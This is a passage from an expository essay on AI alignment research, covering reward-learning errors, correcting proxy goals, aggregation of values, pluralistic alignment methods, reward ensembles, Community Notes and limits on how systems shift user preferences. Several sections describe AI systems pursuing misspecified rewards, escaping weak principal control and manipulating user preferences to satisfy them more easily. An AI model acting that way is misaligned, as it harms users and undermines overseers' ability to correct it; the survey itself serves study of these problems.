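This protection depends on the landscape being smooth. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an environment where a small error leads to the worst possible result. The paper begins with Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream because she wants to be healthy. An AI assistant that concludes she likes the taste of vegetables will cook more of them, when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

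One might hope that such mistakes do little harm, because an agent rewarded for useful intermediate steps will tend to do tasks the way a person would. Marklund and colleagues reject this with an example that has three states:

- an ordinary state, worth 0 per step
- a preparation state, worth −1 per step
- a goal, which is worth a large reward, say 100, and can be reached only through preparation

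After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the ordinary state. Suppose it has to wait there for 100 steps on average before it can prepare again. The best policy is to repeat the cycle, which earns 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. The worst is to stay in preparation forever, which earns −1 per step.

Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives preparation a score of 1 instead of −1. Under this reward, staying in preparation earns 1 per step, while the cycle earns 101 points every 102 steps, or about 0.99 per step. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays in preparation and never reaches the goal. The learned reward differs from the correct one in only one state, by 2 points on a scale from −1 to 100.

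Ordinary methods of learning from human choices can produce much larger errors of this kind. People choose preparation because of what it leads to, but a common method assumes that their choices reflect only immediate rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by everything they expect to follow, the score this method gives each state includes its expected future rewards. In the example, preparation would score about 97 points more than the ordinary state, and the goal about 99 more.

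Their theorem about slight errors covers only this three-state example. They expect similar problems wherever the most valuable states are hard to revisit, while unpleasant but useful states are easy to stay in. Reward distances that limit regret are designed to catch such errors.

### Can people correct the errors in time?

People could also change an AI system's goals as problems appear. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, a person who regularly updates the proxy based on the current allocation of resources can benefit from the system's work even under adversarial assumptions. In the recommendation example, designers who saw diversity and well-being fall below 5 could add them to the proxy or stop the system. People could also limit the system's impact. If it started with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 5 each of diversity and well-being, and had to leave diversity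 and well-being unchanged, it could raise revenue and engagement to 5 each, increasing utility from 12 to 20.

Both remedies require someone to keep track of the omitted values. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe community well-being as extremely hard to measure, which is why designers might leave it out. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) also raises a concern about how far the results apply to real settings. Wolf and colleagues improved their reward model through repeated rounds of correction, but its distance from the target grew again within each round. Corrections therefore have to come before the system has changed too much.

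Economists who study people acting on behalf of others have a less alarming account of imperfect alignment. An employee who has different interests from the employer and can't be monitored perfectly may gain some extra pay or leisure, but usually doesn't ruin the company. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, considers whether AI systems might gain similar advantages, which economists call rents. One commenter asks whether imperfect monitoring alone could produce rents when agents face competition, and suggests that this literature may not be directly relevant to AI. The comparison also assumes that the employer keeps enough control to limit the damage, which may not be true with a very capable AI system.

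### When nearness does track goodness

If we measure distance by loss of value, being closer to the ideal means being better by definition. The metric built from losses measures distance this way for outcomes, and STARC does so approximately for reward functions, but we can't use either to find out what is good.

A distance based on features can work if value has a single smooth peak. For example, if each value contributes separately and has one best level, moving any value towards its best level is always an improvement. This lets us judge progress on one value at a time, but not compare systems that fall short on different values.

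If we know only that value changes gradually, an option's distance from the ideal limits how much worse than the ideal it can be, but doesn't tell us which of two options is better. Suppose value falls by at most 2 points per unit of distance. An option at distance 1 is then at most 2 points worse than the ideal, and an option at distance 4 is at most 8 points worse, but the more distant option could still be the better one. In the hospital example, closing the hospitals without opening the clinics leaves only one reform missing but loses 8 points. Any limit based on the number of missing reforms must therefore allow a loss of at least 8 points for a single missing reform, which is more than the 5 points lost by doing nothing.

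Hammerton and Patra defend reasoning from resemblance as a rule of thumb for when we can't judge value directly. A patient who can get only one of two prescribed medicines, and doesn't know what either is for, might reasonably guess that one is better than none. The guess is likely to be right if the medicines treat unrelated conditions, but it could be dangerous if one controls the other's side effects. Asking whether the medicines work independently would help the patient more than counting how many are missing.

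## What can replace a single ideal point?

A developer who gives up on a single best point still has to decide what an AI system should match. Researchers have proposed several alternatives: a range of acceptable answers, a point that each user picks, a distribution of answers, a score for quality that people of every viewpoint recognise, a minimum set of rules, and norms or processes in place of preferences. Defenders of a single target reply that a system must act in one way in the end, so these proposals may still aggregate people's values, only less visibly.

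### The case for keeping one target

Suppose two patients need the same kidney and a hospital lets an AI system decide who gets it. The system can represent people's disagreement about such cases carefully, but only one patient can have the kidney, so it still needs a rule for turning that disagreement into a decision.

A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 makes the point more general. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set it out before criticising it. Assume that every person maximises expected utility, that the AI system does too, and that they all hold the same beliefs. Assume also that the system prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

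$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

So a system that meets these conditions has a single target, even if its developers never chose the weights.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the theorem's assumptions. If someone's preferences are incomplete, no single utility function represents them, and comparing one person's utility with another's needs a moral justification that the theorem doesn't provide. The theorem also matters less when a system can treat people differently. If each user cares only about the answer they receive, the weighted sum is largest when everyone gets their favourite answer, for any positive weights. The weights matter only if people must share an answer or one person's answer affects someone else.

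A single target needn't follow the majority on every question. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey of alignment and voting theory that standard reward training resembles the Borda count, so it tends to favour compromises that no group strongly objects to. Critics of the Borda count complain that this tendency rewards bland options over distinctive ones.

### A range of acceptable answers

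*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model could respond to a question with every reasonable answer, either listed separately or combined into one. The paper calls this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable. It replaces the ideal point with a region, and the response includes every view in that region, however far it lies from the centre.

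*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* measures success with two fractions. If H is the set of views that people actually support and M is the set that the model presents, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|M\cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|M\cap H|}{|M|}$$

Suppose people hold five distinct views about whether it is wrong to eat meat. If a model presents four views and three of them are among those five, its coverage is 60 percent and its validity is 75 percent. If coverage were the only measure, a model could score well by listing every position it could invent.

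*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests a way of raising coverage. The method starts with 31 values, including Schwartz's ten, several moral theories and ideas such as karma and honour. For each question, it selects the six most relevant values, uses steering vectors to generate a comment expressing each one, and has a language model combine the comments. On a set of health questions, coverage across seven models ranged from 31 to 44 percent, compared with 19 to 39 percent when the same models answered unaided. For two of the seven, asking the model to play several different people gave higher coverage than this method. When the researchers used Schwartz's ten values for every question instead of selecting relevant ones, coverage fell, which suggests that no short, fixed list of dimensions suits every moral question.

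These figures are low, though the models were small or several years old. The scores also came from an automated judge, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* warns that such judges need checking against human assessments, especially for views unfamiliar to the judge.

The instructions to the judge matter too. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a benchmark of 60 questions that groups users by their opinions and checks how many groups a response represents. Under the original instructions, the judge decided whether a user would feel that the whole response expressed their view. The paper changes the test to whether the response contains at least one clear perspective that matches the user's view. A balanced summary will often fail the first test and pass the second, even if the user dislikes most of it.

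When a user wants to know what people think, Overton pluralism avoids aggregation because the system can present all the reasonable views without ranking them. But someone still has to decide which views are reasonable, and different groups would disagree about that. The objection to aggregation also still fully applies when the system has to act. If it is allocating a kidney, for example, it has to choose one patient even when there are several reasonable views about who should get it.

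### A point that the user picks

Sorensen and colleagues also propose steerable pluralism, in which a model adopts a particular perspective when asked. A Catholic school, for example, might ask for answers in keeping with its teaching. This approach still uses an ideal point, but the user or the situation supplies it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of steering, which would include PAL's estimates of each user's ideal point.

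Steering is useful only if the model adopts the perspective faithfully. On a collection of general tests, Zheng and colleagues found that three methods of steering Llama 2, a model from 2023, produced the requested value or answer only 34 to 38 percent of the time. Even when a model's outputs are correct, it may not be following the intended decision process. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) studied whether models follow the decision policies of different organisations. In one domain, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how closely their decision process matched the organisation's. For example, a model might approve the right loans without using the bank's criteria, and the bank might notice only when the economy changes.

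Steering is the alternative that best meets the case for a single target, because users with different values can receive different answers and nobody has to average their values. It works as long as the answers mainly affect the people who asked for them. If a landlord steers a model towards excluding tenants of a certain religion, the tenants are harmed, so developers need limits on steering, and those limits apply to everyone. Developers also have to choose a default for users who never express a preference. Even when steering harms nobody else, a system that adapts to each user may narrow what they read and reinforce what they already believe, as Halpern and colleagues mention in their survey.

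### A distribution of answers

A model can also vary its answers to match how common each opinion is in a population. If 70 percent of a country's adults support a policy and 30 percent oppose it, 70 percent of the model's answers support it. Sorensen and colleagues call this distributional pluralism.

Researchers typically test how well a model matches a population by comparing the model's answers with survey results. Zheng and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. On the general tests, their method achieved a distance of 0.23, compared with 0.38 for a method that has the model play several people and 0.56 for one that combines the outputs of several models. This approach still uses a single ideal point, but each point is now a whole distribution. The population's distribution is the ideal, and a model is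 better aligned the closer its distribution is to that ideal.

A model that matches a population's distribution of answers can satisfy fewer people than one that always gives the majority's answer. In the example above, a user has a 58 percent chance (0.7² + 0.3²) of agreeing with a randomly drawn answer, compared with 70 percent for the majority's answer. Distributional pluralism makes more sense when people care about the whole collection of answers, as when a model simulates a survey or suggests plots to thousands of novelists.

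Matching a distribution of opinions still requires aggregation, because someone has to choose the population and give each member a weight. A model can match the opinions of a country's adults, of its own users or of the whole world, but usually not of all three. For a single decision such as the kidney, sampling from the distribution is a lottery between opinions. The lottery is itself a rule, and people who think it unfair will object to it as they would to any other.

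### Reward models that disagree like people

Comparing survey answers works for questions with a few fixed options. For open-ended responses, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with several, which they call an ensemble. Each reward model rⱼ has a weight αⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. The ensemble's support for response y over response y′ is the total weight of the reward models that score y higher:

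$$\hat p(y,y') = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf 1\big[r_j(y)>r_j(y')\big]$$

If p\*(y, y′) is the share of people who prefer y, the ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated when

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat p(y,y')-p^*(y,y'))^2\big]\le\varepsilon$$

where the average covers prompts and pairs of responses.

Suppose 60 percent of people like short answers and rank three responses A, B, C, from shortest to longest. The other 40 percent like long answers and rank them C, B, A, so 60 percent prefer the shorter response in every pair. Two reward models, one for each ranking and weighted 0.6 and 0.4, reproduce this split exactly. A single reward model that always predicts the majority's choice is wrong about 40 percent of people in every pair, so its squared error is 0.16.

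A single model that predicts probabilities does much better. The best Bradley–Terry fit predicts that 57 percent of people prefer A to B, 57 percent prefer B to C, and 63 percent prefer A to C. These predictions are close to the true percentages, but a chatbot trained to strongly favor high scores from this model would still give everyone short answers. With the ensemble, each reward model can be used to train a separate chatbot, so one of them can still follow the minority's preference.

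A small ensemble of reward models can approximate a population's preferences. If we picked k people at random and gave each person's preferences equal weight, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k), as in an opinion poll. So some ensemble of 25 reward models has a squared error of at most 0.01, however large the population is. Halpern and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, but also show that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt.

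They therefore build ensembles step by step. They train one reward model to predict the share of people who prefer each response, train the next on the remaining errors, and readjust the weights each time. They tested this on four datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair, although one dataset used automated scores as its annotators. Ensembles of only two to four reward models were often noticeably better calibrated on new prompts than any single reward model that always picks one response over the other could be. The gains tapered off at around six models. The reward models also ranked new responses differently from one another, though they differed least on the smallest dataset, which consisted of summaries of Reddit posts.

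Calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee that the ensemble resembles the people. Suppose half of the people rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. An ensemble split evenly between the rankings B, A, C and C, A, B matches them on every pair, because both groups split 50 to 50 on each one. Yet half the ensemble's weight favours B, which none of the people rank first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't rule out such errors and that developers would need richer data, such as people's favourites from larger sets of responses.

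An ensemble might also include extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove outliers from a well-calibrated ensemble without losing too much accuracy, but the guarantee is loose. In one version, with an error of 0.01, a reward model counts as an outlier only if the rate at which it contradicts people exceeds 60 percent plus five times the lowest rate any reward model could achieve.

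The ensemble also doesn't determine what the system will do. Developers can show users a response from each chatbot, let users pick a chatbot, or choose one at random in proportion to its weight. These options correspond to the three forms of pluralism above and have the same strengths and weaknesses. The ensemble postpones aggregation until developers make this choice, and it keeps information about minorities that a single reward model would discard.

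### A position plus a quality everyone values

People who disagree about values may still agree that one answer is clearer or more accurate than another. The valence term that reconciled the spatial model with American votes can represent such shared judgements. If option j is at xⱼ and person i's ideal point is aᵢ, then i's utility is

$$v_j - \|x_j-a_i\|^2$$

where vⱼ is the option's valence. This suggests a target for a system that serves a divided public, which is to look for a high vⱼ and ignore whose side the option is on.

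Community Notes does something similar. On the social network X, users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. The original published version of the algorithm predicts user u's rating of note n with the formula

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + b_u + b_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is a constant, b_u measures how generously the user rates notes, and f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the user and the note. The site shows a note if b_n, the part of the note's support that viewpoint doesn't explain, is high enough.

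Suppose 80 percent of raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 percent have a viewpoint of +1. Everyone in the larger camp rates the first of two notes helpful, and everyone in the smaller camp rates it unhelpful. The second note gets helpful ratings from 70 percent of each camp. The first note has the higher average rating, 80 percent to 70. If we set μ and b_u to zero for simplicity, the formula fits the first note's ratings with b_n = 0.5 and f_n = −0.5, and the second note's with b_n = 0.7 and f_n = 0, so the second note ranks higher by b_n.

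The formula is closely related to an ideal-point model with valence, as we can see by expanding the square:

$$v_j-\|x_j-a_i\|^2 = \big(v_j-\|x_j\|^2\big) + 2\,a_i\cdot x_j - \|a_i\|^2$$

The first term depends only on the option, the last only on the person, and the middle one on both, as in Community Notes. So b_n corresponds to vⱼ − ‖xⱼ‖², which is the option's utility to someone whose ideal point is at zero on the map. A note with a high score would appeal to a rater with a neutral viewpoint.

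But the ratings don't determine which viewpoint is neutral. In the example, zero lies midway between the camps. If we move it to the average rater, at −0.6 on the old scale, the formula fits the ratings equally well, but the first note's score rises to 0.8 and it wins. In practice, penalties on large numbers during training determine where zero lies. The defence of a single target applies fully here, because Community Notes combines opinions into one score, and the technical choice of where to put zero determines whether a large camp can outvote a small one.

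The method also works partly because the site can leave a post without a note when no note appeals to both camps. A chatbot that followed the same rule would have to refuse many questions about abortion, or give answers so cautious that neither side would object.

### A floor with freedom above it

All these approaches could represent views that many people find abhorrent. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites estimates that about 30 percent of adults worldwide believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. It also cites a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable, so an AI system that matched local opinion might help people demand bribes.

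Kazeev and Phan want developers to set a floor that no user or majority can lower. The system should solve the user's actual problem as competently as possible, but only by accurate, honest and lawful means. Above the floor, it should adapt. It can follow local conventions about language and formality, and present or adopt different views on questions such as economic growth against conservation, where no external test shows that one side is right.

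Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are constraints, not terms in a weighted sum. For example, patients who have too much confidence in a treatment are more likely to keep taking it, so a system that weighed honesty against health would exaggerate how well the treatment works whenever the health benefit was large enough. A system that treats honesty as a constraint may choose what to emphasise but must not lie. If no helpful answer meets all the constraints, the system can refuse.

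Laws that require dishonesty are harder to handle. Kazeev and Phan would let a system omit information when a law requires it, as Europe's "right to be forgotten" does, if the system discloses the omission as far as the law allows. If a government requires a system to assert a falsehood, no answer meets the floor, and the developer must either obey or leave the market.

Critics ask who has the authority to set the floor, and whether it just reflects the values of the modern West. Kazeev and Phan reply that each part can be judged by something other than popularity. They judge accuracy against the facts, competence by results, honesty against what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether officials apply rules predictably. They also want developers to publish the floor and their reasons for it, so that affected communities can challenge it.

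This reply is convincing for accuracy but weaker elsewhere. Hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. A model there could accurately report the evidence of harm and still advise a parent that tradition matters more, without saying anything false, dishonest or illegal. The floor would have to include children's welfare to exclude that advice, and there is no external benchmark for how much welfare should count against tradition. How strict the floor is also depends partly on local opinion. Kazeev and Phan accept that an assistant that scolds people for wanting a sales pitch will lose its users, so they settle for a standard of integrity deliberately higher than the surrounding society's.

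The defence's point therefore holds for the matters a floor covers, where someone has to choose one set of rules for everyone. But people may agree on a few prohibitions more easily than on a best answer. The system also needs a method for choosing among the answers the floor permits.

### Norms for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with norms that suit each system's job. They argue that developers already do this without describing it that way. When a company asks people which of two responses is more helpful or less harmful, it is asking which better meets a standard for assistants, and people may not pick the one they would personally enjoy more.

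Their ideal assistant admits that it may not know what the user wants. If the user must choose between incomparable options, it helps them understand the options without claiming that one is best. It puts the user's values ahead of their passing requests, and it refuses to harm other people. A self-driving car would have a different role and different norms, such as the rules of the road.

The norms would come from agreement among everyone with a stake in the system. This is a contractualist approach, meaning it looks for rules that people could justify to one another. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes stories using copyrighted material. If we count preferences, the chatbot should write those stories. A contractualist might instead give the copyright holders a veto, because they could reasonably reject a rule that ignored their claims.

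Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer three responses for cases where people fail to agree. Developers could use the norms that people would agree to in a hypothetical negotiation. Each group could run its own system if it has little effect on outsiders. Where the effects on others are large, people may at least agree on minimal safety standards to avoid the worst outcomes.

Letting each group run its own system avoids a shared target in the same way as steering, and has the same limits. A hypothetical agreement doesn't avoid one, because somebody has to work out what people would accept, and the result depends on the assumed bargaining positions. Kazeev and Phan add that negotiation among people with harmful values may endorse those values. The best argument for the contractualist approach is practical, since drivers who would never agree on how to rank every possible journey can agree to stop at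 red lights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose this as a research programme, so nobody has yet measured whether negotiated norms guide an AI system well in cases the negotiators didn't foresee.

### When the system changes what people want

An AI system may also move the ideal point it is trying to reach. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what people saw in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. It also cites a study of the 2018 American elections in which people who stopped using Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. A system that aims only to satisfy people's preferences could succeed by making those preferences easier to satisfy.

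Kanwal and Tran let the system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five conditions on how it may change the person:

- It shouldn't set their short-term wants against their goals and deeper values.
- They should endorse what happened when they look back on it.
- It may shift their preferences only so far and so fast.
- It shouldn't make their factual beliefs less accurate.
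- The less certain it is about what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

The limit on shifting preferences uses a distance. If θₜ stands for the person's preferences at time t, π for the system's way of acting and π₀ for a baseline, the system's influence at time t is

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb E_\pi[\theta_t],\ \mathbb E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Δₜ is the distance at time t between a person's preferences and the path those preferences would otherwise have taken. Both Δₜ and its sum over time must stay below set limits. Because the distance is measured from that path, there is no ideal point to approach.

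For example, suppose a viewer likes 20-minute videos and would keep liking them under the baseline. With a new recommendation system, the preferred length falls to 19, 17 and then 14 minutes over three weeks. The influence is 1, 3 and 6 minutes, for a total of 10. If the limits are 5 minutes at any time and 8 in total, the system breaks both in the third week.

This limit is needed partly because a system that changed someone enough could get them to endorse almost anything, so their later approval proves little on its own. But the formula compares averages, which can hide large effects. If a system is equally likely to push someone towards either political extreme, their expected position stays the same and the measured influence is zero.

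The choice of baseline is also a moral decision. Using no system as the baseline would protect people from manipulation, but it would also prevent the system from helping them overcome an existing addiction or prejudice. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor instead. They leave the baseline, the distance and all the limits for others to specify, and they haven't tested the framework. They also discuss an earlier criterion, which accepts a system's behaviour only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. This criterion would often require the system to do nothing, though it sounds safer.

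The defence of a single target assumes that people's values exist before the system aggregates them. If the system helps to create those values, a developer who optimises one target may be choosing the values as well. Aggregation is still needed, but now within one person, because someone has to decide how much the present self counts against the future one. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people weight the utilities of their past, present and future selves and add them up, which is Harsanyi's formula applied to a single life.

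### Learning values without a fixed truth

Some researchers go further and doubt that there is any correct set of values for an AI system to find. They start from how much our judgements depend on context. We usually think it is fine to leave a party early, but not if it is our sister's hen party, and no list of such exceptions is ever complete. This dependence on context doesn't by itself rule out a right answer for each situation, and a separate ideal point could represent each of those answers.

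The difficulty of comparing people's utilities provides a better argument. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the last biscuit. Alice says it would give her one unit of happiness and Bob says 3.5, but their units may differ, and no neutral scale exists to convert them. In *The Pursuit of Happiness*, Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms conclude that no fact determines which of them would enjoy it more. If Bob lets Alice have it, and does the same next time, they have settled on one of several possible conventions. An AI system could learn to predict the conventions people reach, without looking for a true total of happiness.

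Under this approach, there is no correct choice to discover, but the system must still choose, and a convention gives it a definite way to act. This is risky because a convention can also form because one person is stronger than another. If Bob always grabs the biscuit and Alice stops objecting, that is also a stable convention, and a system that only predicts conventions would learn to give Bob the biscuit.

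To criticise such a convention, people need a way to correct the system's standards as well as its answers. The researcher Abram Demski has proposed systems that accept feedback on their answers, on how they interpret that feedback, and so on, with no final level. A later correction can therefore always overrule an earlier one. But the system still acts on the feedback it has received so far, so people who have already given feedback have more influence than those who haven't yet had the chance.
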